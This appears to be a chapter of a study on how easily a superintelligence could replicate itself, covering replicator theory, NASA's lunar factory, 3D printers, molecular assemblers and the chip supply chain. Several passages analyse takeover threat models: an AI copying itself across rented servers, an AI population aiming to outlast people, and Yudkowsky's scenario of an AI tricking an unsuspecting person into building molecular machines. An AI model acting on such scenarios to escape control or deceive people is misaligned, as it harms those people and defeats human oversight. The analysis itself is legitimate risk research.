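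Minsky told them he didn't remember making the claim and gave them a new estimate. He said a person might need 10 to 100 million pieces of knowledge at a few hundred bits each, which might come to a few hundred megabytes. At 300 megabytes, or 2.4 billion bits, a mind would hold about 260 times as much information as *E. coli*. The 300-megabyte figure is near the bottom of Minsky's range, and 100 million pieces of knowledge would raise the ratio to about 2,600.

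So replicators probably need less information than minds, but estimates of how much less are not very reliable. Freitas and Merkle give ranges that overlap, with replicators of various kinds needing up to 10¹² bits, hundreds of times the low estimate for human memory.

A more serious problem is that the bits on the tape don't include the information in the surroundings. Freitas and Merkle calculate that it would take about 10²⁹ bits to specify every atom in a 100-kilogram human body if the atoms were placed at random. The human genome contains fewer than 10¹⁰ bits. They attribute the difference to redundancy in the body's structure, but the laws of chemistry also account for some of it. A gene lists a protein's building blocks in order, and the chain then folds according to the laws of physics. Elsewhere in the book, Freitas and Merkle accept the general point that a replicator may have a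 short description because its parts or surroundings contain most of the information needed.

Their comparison is also about replicators without minds. An AI that copied itself would have to copy whatever made it intelligent, as well as its means of replication. This adds little difficulty if the AI copies only its software, since a computer can copy a large file as exactly as a small one. But copying the hardware too would be a major difficulty, because the offspring needs chips that can run the mind, which a simple replicator can do without.

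Freitas and Merkle expected basic replicators to arrive long before AI, and to have no AI on board. Computer worms, often only a few kilobytes long, fit this prediction. Physical machines don't fit it, because language models can now write working programs, including the small replicators in Hintze's *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), while no machine yet makes a complete copy of itself from raw materials. Even if today's AI falls short of what they had in mind, building a physical replicator has proved harder than one would expect from counting bits.

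### Finding the right description

A short description can be very hard to find. A 20-character password fits on a sticky note, but guessing it could take longer than the age of the universe. The 1,500-bit machine in the table is one of 2¹⁵⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴⁵¹) possible strings of that length. Freitas and Merkle count over 10⁷⁰ classes of physical replicator in their classification, and call this space "largely unexplored by human engineers".

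Large numbers like these don't prove that the search is hard, because the difficulty also depends on how common replicators are and whether near misses help guide the search. In some artificial worlds, replicators are fairly common. The computer scientist John Koza generated 12.5 million short programs at random and found a few that copied themselves. According to Sipper, Koza estimated the chance of this at between one in a million and one in a billion. When Hui-Hsien Chou and Reggia filled a grid with random components, small replicating loops regularly appeared as long as the components were dense enough.

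Small changes to the rules of a cellular automaton usually make a replicating pattern fall apart. When Jason Lohn and James Reggia used simulated evolution to search for rules that would let a pattern replicate, they couldn't reward only successful replication, because none of their starting rules was likely to produce it. They also had to reward partial progress, such as producing more of each component and keeping neighbouring components together. The search then usually took about 150 generations.

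The experiments give some support to the view that replication is easy, but a computer can test a program in a fraction of a second, and the parts are free. If Koza had needed a day to build and test each candidate, the work would have taken more than 34,000 years. A superintelligence wouldn't rely on trial and error alone, because it could use physics to rule out nearly all the bad designs before building anything. How much this would help depends on how well its simulations predicted the behaviour of real machines, which can't be inferred from von Neumann's proof or the size of a genome.

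### The argument from definition

If a superintelligence by definition far outperforms people in virtually all domains, it should be much better than they are at designing machines that replicate.

This argument has a small gap, because "virtually all" allows exceptions. But it would be odd if engineering were one of them, and the conclusion is probably true. However, it only compares a superintelligence with people, and being much better than people at a task doesn't make the task easy, especially if people have never managed it. A superintelligence might need 30 years for something that would take human engineers 300.

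The nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall complained of a "really remarkable lack of even one detailed design" for the physical machine that von Neumann had imagined. The problem may be extremely hard, or few people may have worked on it because ordinary factories do the job well enough. If the second explanation is right, a superintelligence that wanted a replicator might make fast progress. But even Freitas and Merkle, who are optimists, suggest that few people have worked on large physical replicators because such machines take "a great deal of effort to design and to build".

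A superintelligence that had worked out how to build a self-replicating factory would still need something else to build the first one. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner's remark that a genetic code contains "only a description of the executive function, not the function itself". DNA alone in a test tube does nothing, because it needs a cell to read it. Similarly, the superintelligence would have the design, which in von Neumann's terms is the tape, but no constructor to carry it out. At present, it would have to rely on existing factories, which people own and run.

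Building and testing also take time, however fast the designer thinks. Suppose human engineers would need ten years to develop a self-replicating factory, six for thinking and four for building and testing. An AI that thought infinitely fast would still need four years, so it would be only two and a half times as fast. Better thinking could also reduce the number of tests, and if the AI needed only a quarter as many, it would finish in one year. Nobody knows the real proportions, but they affect the answer more than the definition of superintelligence does.

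For software replication, the argument from definition is much stronger. The design already exists, since people copy programs from one computer to another every day, and each test takes minutes instead of months. A superintelligence should be at least as good at this as a competent system administrator, but it might lack permission to use the computers or money to pay for them.

### No organism is self-contained

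Many of these objections say that a replicator depends on something it doesn't make, such as von Neumann's parts or the laws of his grid. A good reply is that every organism does too. Hintze says people often wrongly think that a self-replicator must build itself entirely from scratch. Humans need a mate, and amino acids that their bodies can't make. A virus needs a host to provide nearly everything, including the machinery that copies it.

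Hintze credits the point about building from scratch to Sipper's 1998 review. Sipper doesn't put it in those words, but he gives many examples. In the 1950s the geneticist Lionel Penrose, helped by his son Roger, shook a box of simple mechanical blocks with a linked "seed" among them, and the loose blocks joined up into copies of the seed. This required ready-made blocks and someone to shake the box. In Tierra, a simulated world in which programs compete for memory and processor time, the ecologist Thomas Ray saw parasites evolve that reproduced using larger programs' copying code.

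The reply works against the objection that an AI copying itself between rented servers isn't really replicating because people made the servers. By that standard, no living thing replicates either. But the reply doesn't show that this dependence is harmless to the AI. Smallpox spread for centuries, yet it could reproduce only in people, so vaccination was able to stop it. The last natural case was in 1977. Soil bacteria would be far harder to eradicate because nobody controls the supply of what they live on.

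An AI that replicates only as software is more like smallpox than the soil bacteria, because people could withdraw the computers and electricity it depends on, though doing so would seriously harm them too. A machine population would have to be self-sufficient to resemble the bacteria.

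## Engineering designs for machines that build machines

For decades, engineers have tried to design machines that could build more of themselves, mostly for use in space, where every kilogram sent from Earth is expensive. The designs give some idea of how much of itself a machine population could make and what it would still need from people. Nobody has built any of the large designs, and existing machines copy much less of themselves than those designs call for.

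### Closure and its arithmetic

A replicating system's closure is the share of its own needs that it can supply. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), from a 1980 summer study, distinguishes three kinds. Matter closure means that the system can obtain all its materials and make all its parts from them. Energy closure means that it generates enough power, in the right form, to build a copy. Information closure means that it can control the whole process. A lunar factory that engineers ran by remote control from Earth might have matter and energy closure but lack information closure.

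A superintelligence would help most with information closure, because it could run the factory itself. It might also improve matter closure by designing machines that need fewer kinds of parts. But intelligence cannot substitute for a missing part. For example, a robot without motors cannot move, however good its software is.

Closure for a product is also different from closure for the factory that makes it. Freitas and Merkle describe Henry Ford's River Rouge plant near Detroit, which took in ore, coal and rubber from the company's own mines and plantations and turned out finished cars. To replicate, the plant would also have had to make its own furnaces, presses and railway. They quote the engineer George Friedman, who points out that all the factories in the United States together clearly can produce more factories. This proves that complete closure is possible for a large economy with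 human workers. It is much less clear how small such a system could be, or whether it could work without people. NASA says that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown".

If a system makes a share *c* of its own mass, each tonne of new machinery needs 1 − *c* tonnes of imports. Each imported tonne therefore supports 1 ÷ (1 − *c*) tonnes of new machinery. At 96% closure this is

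1 ÷ 0.04 = 25 tonnes.

The table applies the formula to a 100-tonne factory that doubles in mass every year.

| Closure by mass | New machinery per imported tonne | Imports in year 1 (tonnes) | Imports in year 10 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.3 | 30 | 15,360 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 5,120 |
| 96% | 25 | 4 | 2,048 |
| 99% | 100 | 1 | 512 |
| 100% | No limit | 0 | 0 |

Imports have to double whenever the factory does. Raising closure from 96% to 99% cuts imports to a quarter, but two more years of doubling bring them back to the original amount. If imports were fixed at 4 tonnes a year, the factory with 96% closure would add only 100 tonnes a year instead of doubling, much like the robot factory with a limited supply of chips. High closure therefore saves a lot of freight, but the machines still don't control their own growth.

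### NASA's lunar factory

In 1979 NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, said in a speech that the technology for a self-replicating factory already existed and that engineers could develop one in "a decade or so". The leaders of the next year's summer study preferred to avoid the subject because it was controversial. According to Freitas and Merkle, Frosch came in the third week and insisted that the study cover it, and four participants left another team to work on it. One of them was Freitas, who also edited the final report, so both the design and this account come from an enthusiast.

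The team designed two factories, one that builds complete copies of itself and one that grows. The growing factory, which NASA describes in more detail, starts as a 100-tonne "seed" that lands on the Moon and unfolds into a disc 120 metres across. Paving robots melt lunar soil into basalt slabs for the floor. Mining robots dig soil from a circular pit around the disc and carry it to chemical plants, which use acid to extract the useful elements. Furnaces and laser tools turn these into parts. Assembly robots then build the parts into products, new sections of the factory, or a complete second seed. A roof of solar cells supplies the power.

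| Subsystem | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3 to 76.4 |
| Solar roof | 22 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1 to 20.4 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Warehouse, transport vehicles and fixed assembly robots | 2.1 to 3.2 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Total | 63.1 to 145.6 |

The 100-tonne mass and the one-year replication time were both starting assumptions. The team chose 100 tonnes partly because about four Apollo missions could have carried it and partly because it lay between earlier estimates. It then calculated how heavy each subsystem would have to be to produce 100 tonnes of machinery a year. The estimates of the total ranged from below 100 tonnes to above it, which shows that the assumptions are consistent, but not that such a factory would work. NASA calls the numbers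 "only crude estimates".

The lower total also can't include a plant for making electronics, because it allows only 0.1 tonnes for all fabrication, and the study lists that plant at 3 tonnes, in brackets. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the same study, gives the plant 7 tonnes. Either figure would be a small part of the seed, but the disagreement suggests that the team knew less about the electronics plant than about any other part of the factory, even though it was the most important part.

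The *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* describes another group's design for a 37-tonne lunar installation with a six-tonne chemical plant. In 90 days its machine shop would build another chemical plant, another machine shop and another mass driver (an electric launcher for throwing material into space). The installation would be four times as fast as NASA's seed, with little more than a third of the mass.

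The growth figures also depend on how the factories share work. With ordinary doubling, NASA's factory would reach an output of 51,200 tonnes a year after ten working years, including one for setup. The study also says output could reach about a million tonnes a year in the same time, but this assumes that the factories share work perfectly, so that a thousand of them finish the next one in a thousandth of a year. Its growth table counts two calendar years for every working year, presumably because solar-powered machines would stop during the long lunar night.

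The team thought 100% closure achievable in principle but suggested that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 or 95% and import the rest. It called the imports "vitamin parts", after the nutrients that an animal needs but can't make. They included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The study cites a range of 90 to 96% from earlier work, but that work was about factories in space that didn't have to replicate, so the range isn't an estimate of how much of itself the lunar factory could make.

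The team also proposed a way to find out, in four phases:

- In phase A, a robot assembles a copy of itself from ready-made parts, and the copy has to do the same.
- In phase B, the robot also assembles useful products.
- In phase C, people supply only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and the system makes all the parts, including those of its own part-making machines.
- In phase D, it starts from soil and ore.

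NASA did not fund the plan, and Frosch left when the presidency changed in 1981. His forecast of a decade or so has proved far too short, partly for lack of money.

### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

Rare elements are one difficulty. NASA's team calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of machinery. For a single element, this is the element's share of the machinery's mass, divided by its share of the soil's mass and by the extraction efficiency.

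Suppose, for example, that copper makes up 1% of a machine. The study assumed soil with 14.4 parts per million of copper and an efficiency of 93%, which gives

0.01 ÷ (0.0000144 × 0.93) ≈ 747 kilograms of soil.

Aluminium makes up 6.8% of the soil, so if the machine used 1% aluminium instead, 0.16 kilograms would be enough. The lunar factory's wires are aluminium, insulated with spun basalt.

A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need nearly 3,000 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. The team's own design used only 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms. For either factory, 14 kilograms or less would supply more than 90% of the material. A designer can therefore avoid much of the difficulty by choosing common elements, and a superintelligence should be good at that kind of problem.

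Parts are a harder problem than elements. When a factory can't make a part, the designers have to add a machine that can, but that machine has parts of its own, some of which may need further machines. If each kind of part requires, on average, *r* new kinds, a design that starts with 1,000 kinds grows to 1,000 ÷ (1 − *r*) kinds, which is 2,000 if *r* is one half and 10,000 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the number of kinds grows without limit.

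As NASA argues, the list must end, because existing industry uses a finite number of parts and processes. But that number could be so large that the smallest complete system is about as big as a national economy.

A rigorous proof of parts closure would list every part in the seed and show that the factory could make each one in time. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* estimates that such a proof would take tens of thousands of working hours even for a simple system, and doesn't attempt one. It argues instead that casting, extrusion, laser machining and metal vapour deposition could make most of the parts on a general list, such as bolts, gaskets and pipes.

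The appendix does check speed. If the seed consists of a million parts of 100 grams each, a robot that makes moulds for 100 parts at a time has about 52 minutes per batch, or half a minute per part. The appendix calls this feasible because most parts would be simple. But the plaster moulds are accurate to about a tenth of a millimetre, thousands of times the size of the features on a modern chip.

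Chips present these difficulties, and the equipment for making them is also heavy. Friedman, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, observes that it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of microchips, so a designer who wants to save weight leaves the equipment on Earth and sends finished chips. This is sensible for a space mission, but it makes closure by mass a misleading measure of independence, because a robot that can make 99.9% of its own mass but none of its processors can't make a working robot on its own.

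### Starting with less than a replicator

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, suggest avoiding the heavy equipment of a complete replicator by landing about 7.7 tonnes of machines that couldn't copy themselves. These would use poor alloys to make cruder machines, which would make better ones, until the sixth generation needed nothing from Earth. The lunar industry would make 90% of its own electronics in the third generation, then 95%, 99% and finally 100%.

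In the faster version of the model, 41 tonnes from Earth grow into as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment. In a slower version, 12 tonnes become 156. The arithmetic of closure also holds in the model. If the lunar industry never makes its own chips, the mass of chips it needs from Earth grows exponentially, and within a few decades they alone become too expensive to launch.

The plan's weak point is its robots. People on Earth would operate them at first, but the robots would eventually have to build lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, "as easily as human workers build them on Earth". Metzger and colleagues base this on expected progress in robotics, and they leave the cost of developing the technology out of the estimate. They also assume faster manufacturing than the 3D printers of the time, which made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms of parts an hour. With those printers, a generation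 could take ten years instead of two.

In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) propose a much less ambitious design, a spacecraft of less than 100 kilograms that would mine asteroids, print metal parts and assemble them with a robotic arm. It would make structures, brackets, antennas and other mechanical parts. Its computers, sensors, radios, solar cells, optics and wiring would come from Earth, and the first probe would carry a stock of them for its descendants.

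The paper says the probe could replicate roughly 70% of its mass. Its breakdown gives 67%, with 47 kilograms that the probe makes and 23 that it doesn't. Even 67% may be too high, because the 47 kilograms seem to include the whole mining and printing modules, although the paper elsewhere lists their circuits and cables among the parts to bring. To have ten descendants, a probe would need 230 kilograms of stored parts, 23 for each copy, and replication would stop when these ran out.

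Borgue and Hein list immature AI as the first constraint on their design. They keep the probe small partly because no existing AI could manage a large mine and factory, and they leave some of the navigation to people on Earth. A superintelligence would remove this constraint, but the probe would still run out of chips.

Storing the instructions is no longer a problem. NASA estimated that a complete description of its seed factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap phone.

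### What people have built

The most successful partial replicator is a 3D printer. The engineer Adrian Bowyer started the RepRap project at the University of Bath in 2005, and in 2008 one of its machines printed the plastic parts for a second. RepRap printers make their own brackets, gears and other plastic components, which are about half their parts, not counting nuts and bolts. People buy the motors, steel rods, circuit boards and heating elements, and assemble the machine.

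*RepRap – the Replicating Rapid Prototyper* (Jones, Haufe, Sells and colleagues, 2011) estimated that the number of RepRap printers had reached about 4,500 in two and a half years. If they began with a single machine, their number doubled about every two and a half months. They spread this quickly because thousands of people wanted one and could order the motors from a shop. Partial replicators can therefore multiply fast, but only as long as people willingly supply the missing parts, as they might for a useful AI.

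Laboratory robots have done the reverse, assembling copies without making any of the parts. In 2005 Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University built robots out of ten-centimetre cubes that swivelled and held on to each other with electromagnets. A tower of four cubes picked up more cubes from fixed loading points and stacked them into a second tower in about two and a half minutes. Each cube already contained a motor and processor, so the robot copied only the arrangement. Borgue and Hein report that other robotic replicators have also used prefabricated parts. This work belongs in phase A on NASA's scale.

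More recent work hasn't moved much further along the scale. *Robot Metabolism* (2025), by Philippe Wyder and colleagues at Columbia University, described bars with magnetic ends that could join into larger robots and absorb spare bars to grow or to replace damaged ones. One robot could also help another form. Again, people made every bar, including its motors, battery and controller. The same year, the American company Figure announced a factory where it wanted its humanoid robots to help build more humanoids. This would be a much larger operation, but it is a plan for assembly, and outside suppliers would still make the chips.

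No machine has yet completed phase C, and that gap matters more than the speed of any one robot in judging how hard it would be for a superintelligence to replicate itself.

### The molecular short cut

All these designs have trouble with parts because making the parts takes so many different machines. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a machine that could make nearly everything itself. His "assembler" would be smaller than a cell. It would hold a reactive molecule at the end of an arm, press it against a chosen spot on the object it was building so that the two bonded, and repeat this millions of times. Since the assembler would itself be an arrangement of atoms, it could build another assembler, using only energy, instructions and simple chemicals.

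Freitas and Merkle use a later design of Drexler's to show how much this would improve the ratio of mass. They put the mass of a chip-making machine at about 35,000 times that of its product. Drexler's arm would have about 4 million atoms in about 50 parts, so it would be only about 50 times as heavy as one of the parts it had to make. If it placed a million atoms a second, it would process its own mass in

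4 million ÷ 1 million = 4 seconds.

The calculation is correct, but nobody has built the arm, and the rate of a million atoms a second is a design target. The calculation also leaves out the equipment that would supply the arm with molecules and correct its errors.

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in Scientific American in 2001 that such assemblers were impossible, for two reasons. A chemical reaction involves many atoms around the new bond, so controlling it would take many tiny fingers, and these wouldn't fit because they are made of atoms too. The fingers would also stick to the atoms they were moving.

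Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that pick up single atoms. A tool would carry a whole reactive molecule to the workpiece, and the ordinary forces between the two would complete the reaction. He cited the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, as a molecular machine that follows instructions without such fingers. In a published exchange of letters in 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, which rules out products such as steel or silicon chips. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they worked without water. Drexler said that mechanical positioning would replace the enzyme. Smalley thought this naive, because pushing two molecules together doesn't ensure that they react as intended.

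Smalley's objections work well against a machine that could put any atom anywhere. They are weaker against one that repeatedly uses a few dependable reactions, which is closer to what Drexler had in mind. But Drexler's replies don't identify a set of reactions that would be enough to build an assembler, and the ribosome shows only that molecular machines can make the sort of thing that cells make. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed or error rates that such manufacturing might reach, and that only experiments could settle the matter.

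Writers on superintelligence were drawn to molecular machines that could build other machines, because these would let an AI skip the mines, robots and chip factories. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a system that learned to predict how proteins fold. It would order custom-made molecules from commercial laboratories and get an unsuspecting person to combine them into a primitive molecular machine, which would build a better one. He thought the process might take about a week. Bostrom included a similar scenario in *Superintelligence*.

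The scenario turns replication from an industrial problem into a design problem, and design is where a superintelligence would have its greatest advantage. If the technology works, a superintelligence might be able to replicate its hardware soon after it is created, and the imports that limit every larger design would hardly matter. Otherwise, the AI would still need robots and factories. Much of the disagreement about how easily a superintelligence could replicate is about this technology.

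One of Yudkowsky's steps, solving protein folding, has largely happened. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of most proteins in a standard test with high accuracy, and other researchers now use AI to design proteins that don't exist in nature. Nobody has yet built an assembler. AlphaFold isn't a superintelligence, so this doesn't refute the scenario, but it suggests that protein folding was not the main obstacle. Someone would still have to work out how to use soft proteins in water to make a machine that builds hard materials, and that would probably take many experiments, each of which takes time.

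Chemists have built much simpler molecular machines. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made a ring-shaped molecule that moved along a track, picked up three amino acids in order and joined them into a short chain. It took many hours to do what a ribosome does in less than a second, and it used up its track. Other researchers have moved single atoms on a surface with the tip of a microscope. This shows that mechanical positioning works at that scale, although the microscope is many orders of magnitude larger than the atoms.

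The nearest thing to replication at small scale uses living cells. In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported that clusters of frog cells swimming in a dish pushed loose cells into piles, which grew into new swimming clusters. An AI program found a shape for the parent that kept this going for more generations. The clusters closely resemble the machine that von Neumann imagined in a sea of spare parts, since both assemble copies from parts that someone else has to provide.

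## Whether AI could replace the industry that makes its chips

An AI population that wanted to outlast people would need its own version of today's chip industry, unless molecular machines can make its chips. That industry spans several continents, and at some stages only one to three companies can do the work.

### One processor, traced back to the quartz

Several estimates of machine growth use Nvidia's H100, an AI processor from 2022. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a million of them need up to 700 megawatts before cooling, most of the output of a large nuclear reactor. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and it expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. That is still a small share, so the main difficulty is getting enough power to one place quickly. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie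 put the average wait for a large power transformer in the United States at 128 weeks.

The H100 is a package in which the processor sits beside several stacks of memory on a shared silicon base. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the processor, also does most of this packaging. A shortage of packaging lines limited the supply of AI processors in 2023 and 2024. The Japanese company Ajinomoto makes nearly all the insulating film used in the layers beneath that base.

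Memory was in especially short supply in late 2026. Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix make about 90% of the world's DRAM, the working memory of computers, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026). AI processors use stacked DRAM called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which competes with ordinary DRAM for the same factory capacity. CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026) reports that Samsung has already allocated its whole 2027 output of HBM4, a recent type, and that demand for HBM is about twice the supply. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030, according to Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026). New factories won't help soon. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026) reports that one $13 billion SK Hynix plant should start work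 only in 2030.

TSMC makes the processor itself by building up circuits on a silicon wafer, which takes about a thousand steps and three months. Construction of its first plant in Arizona began in 2021, and volume production began in late 2024. The finest patterns require lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, as the host explains in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a 2024 80,000 Hours podcast interview. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, and its mirrors come from a single German company, Zeiss.

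The wafers begin as molten silicon in crucibles of very pure quartz. Much of that quartz comes from mines around one small town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. When Hurricane Helene stopped the mines in September 2024, chip production continued because companies had stockpiles and the mines reopened within weeks, but a longer closure would have been much more serious.

Before any of this, Nvidia's engineers have to design the chip, using software from a handful of companies. AI could probably take over this stage first, since a design is a set of files. But a company that designs its own chips still depends on the rest of the supply chain. In a debate with Lee, Cotra notes that Google has its own AI processors but TSMC is still the bottleneck for making them.

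### Skilled hands and the robots of 2026

Machines already carry wafers around a modern chip plant, and Lee expects that companies have automated most of the other routine tasks too. People remain largely because machines break and someone has to know how to fix them. ASML's engineers install and service its lithography machines. Electricians and pipefitters build data centres, and miners and power-line crews work in places not designed for robots. Most of the work that still needs skilled workers is therefore irregular, which makes it hard to automate.

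Cotra believes that companies are making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but agrees that they are not very useful yet. She thinks the main problem is their software, while Lee is more concerned about their hardware. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply the right amount of force, whereas a robot that can dance may still crush what it picks up. Lee also doubts that robots last long enough between repairs.

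Experience in factories gives both of them some support. The American company Figure said in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant over eleven months. This was a single repetitive task, though, and the robots ran for only about 1,250 hours, less than a full-time worker's year. Figure also said the robots' forearms broke down more often than any other component.

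A robot that works may still spread slowly. When Lee saw Starship's delivery robots carrying lunch along pavements six years ago, they seemed likely to spread everywhere, but they haven't. He suspects that repairs, human support and thin profits held them back. In factories, a simple fixed machine can often do 90% of a task more cheaply than a humanoid robot, as long as a person brings it the parts. Ordinary commercial automation could therefore become very extensive and still need people.

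Cotra expects general-purpose robotics to overcome this. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but models trained on a broad range of text could code, converse and write essays at about the same time. She thinks physical work will follow the same pattern. The comparison is reasonable, but the text used to train those models already existed, and somebody has to collect the data about physical work.

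### The industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar, researchers at Forethought, argue that machines could soon multiply much faster than any industry does now. They expect AI to master mental work first. Physical industry would then speed up in three stages.

AI would begin by directing human workers through phones and headsets, much as Cotra described to Lee. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would double each worker's productivity. Better planning would make the average firm about three times as productive, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double the number of manual workers. The combined factor is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which they round to 10.

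In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman calculated that the car industry could make a billion human-sized robots a year if it switched to making robots and produced the same mass of machinery. This gives a useful sense of scale, but it doesn't show that the industry could get enough motors, sensors and chips.

In the second stage, robots would build more robots, along with the factories and mines they need. No single robot would have to copy itself, as long as the machines could collectively reproduce themselves. Davidson and Hadshar say that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. They think the next doublings might take about a year each with today's physical technology and unlimited AI labour, although at the end of their appendix they say "a few years".

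The third stage is molecular manufacturing, which Drexler proposed. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling might then take days or weeks, and they cite fruit flies, which have brains and can double their numbers in days. *When will AI transform the physical world?* by Davidson and MacAskill also discusses the case for weekly doubling. Flies prove that physics allows this speed, but like bacteria, they don't need to build chip plants to reproduce.

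### From payback time to doubling time

The figure of about a year depends on how quickly machines can pay for themselves. Suppose a factory system takes *T* years to produce new machinery worth as much as its own construction cost, and that it reinvests everything. In each year it then grows by 1/*T* of its current size. Growth in proportion to size is exponential, so after *t* years the system is e^(*t*/*T*) times as large, and it has doubled when

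*t* = *T* × ln 2 ≈ 0.69*T*.

A system that earns back its cost in one year would double in about eight months. Doubling takes less time than payback because the new machinery starts producing before the original has paid for itself.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate *T* in two ways. The first uses the value that American manufacturers produced in 2022, about $2.6 trillion, and their physical capital, $5.4 trillion (the note prints billions by mistake). The payback time is therefore 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about 2.1 years, and the formula gives a doubling time of 1.4 years. Davidson and Hadshar don't apply the formula themselves, but they argue that better management by AI would bring the doubling time down to a year or less. This method's weakness is that it counts everything in dollars. American factories make a lot of food, fuel and medicine, and a breakfast cereal plant can't produce machine tools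 of equal value.

Their other method starts from a single robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's speed, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But today's price spreads the cost of the robot factory over perhaps ten years. If the factories had to double in two years, the price of each robot would have to include five times as much of that cost. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about one year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the price.

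In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman puts the price of an H100 chip at about $30,000, or 300 hours' pay for a skilled worker earning $100 an hour. He thinks the chip's computing power is close to that of a human brain, although it has less memory. If it could do the worker's job without stopping, it would pay for itself in under two weeks. He accepts that rapid expansion would raise the price. TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned plant worth about $100 billion. To recover the value of that plant from one year's sales, on top of its usual revenue, it would have had to charge about 2.4 times as much. At 2.4 times the price, an H100 would still pay for itself in about a month.

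However, this is a financial payback. A buyer who has earned enough for a second H100 still has to wait for TSMC to make it, and the wage of $100 an hour would fall if millions of chips offered the same service. Shulman himself distinguishes financial from physical returns on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he tries to estimate the physical doubling time for robots. He says that building a whole factory for one year's output would raise capital costs about tenfold, but cheaper designs and eliminating most wages could offset this. He expects the number of robots to double in less than a year, and later in months.

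Shulman thinks a doubling time of one month is achievable for energy. By the formula, solar panels would have to generate as much energy as it took to make them and their factories in about six weeks. He says the best panels in sunny deserts now take about two-thirds of a year, so they would need to do this five to six times faster, before counting the extra cost of building factories quickly.

The formula also assumes that new investment starts producing immediately. If it takes *L* years to start, the yearly growth rate *g* satisfies

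*g* = e^(−*gL*) ÷ *T*,

and the doubling time is 0.69 ÷ *g*. The table gives the results.

| Payback time | Doubling time with no delay | With a one-year delay | With a three-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.5 months | 9 months | 16 months |
| 1 year | 8 months | 15 months | 24 months |
| 2 years | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |

With a three-year delay, slightly shorter than TSMC's in Arizona, cutting the payback time from two years to five months only halves the doubling time. Faster construction would therefore matter a great deal. Davidson and Hadshar point out that companies have built very ambitious factories in under a year, such as Tesla's car plant in Shanghai. A chip plant is harder to build because it needs extremely clean rooms and its equipment takes a long time to install and adjust.

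Growth could also speed up as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from the experience of other industries that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If it doubled after every three, and the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take six months each, and so on. Thirty doublings, enough to turn 100,000 robots into about 100 trillion, would then take just under six years instead of 30.

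This acceleration has to stop at some point. With the most favourable learning rate, Davidson and Hadshar's calculation ends with robots doubling in less than a second, which is impossible. They also warn that factories or other infrastructure might improve more slowly than robots and limit overall growth.

### One missing input

An AI processor needs a chip, memory, packaging and power, and a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of another. Suppose the supply of memory grows by 20% a year while the supply of everything else doubles. After five years, the other supplies have grown 32-fold, but factories can make only about 2.5 times as many processors.

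Robots would add to the demand for memory. Micron estimates that a humanoid could need 200 gigabytes or more, according to TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* (2026). At 200 gigabytes each, Shulman's billion robots a year would need as much memory as 25 billion phones with 8 gigabytes each, or about 20 years of the world's phone sales.

Shulman gives a good reason to doubt that chip factories are inherently slow to build. He argues on 80,000 Hours that ASML and TSMC expand much more slowly than they could because they would lose a lot of money if demand fell. Howell (2026) likewise notes in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that the memory shortage could end in overcapacity. A machine economy could build faster if its demand for chips were certain. Shulman also considers the shortage of trained staff one of the biggest obstacles to expansion, and AI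 could end that shortage.

The memory shortage is evidence that money alone doesn't expand chip production quickly. Samsung's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 783% higher than a year earlier, CNews reports, yet the company expects supply to stay short into 2028. SK Hynix blames difficult processes and the time it takes to build plants. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the companies have an interest in warning of shortages, since worried customers sign long contracts, and none of them has AI that can do all its engineering.

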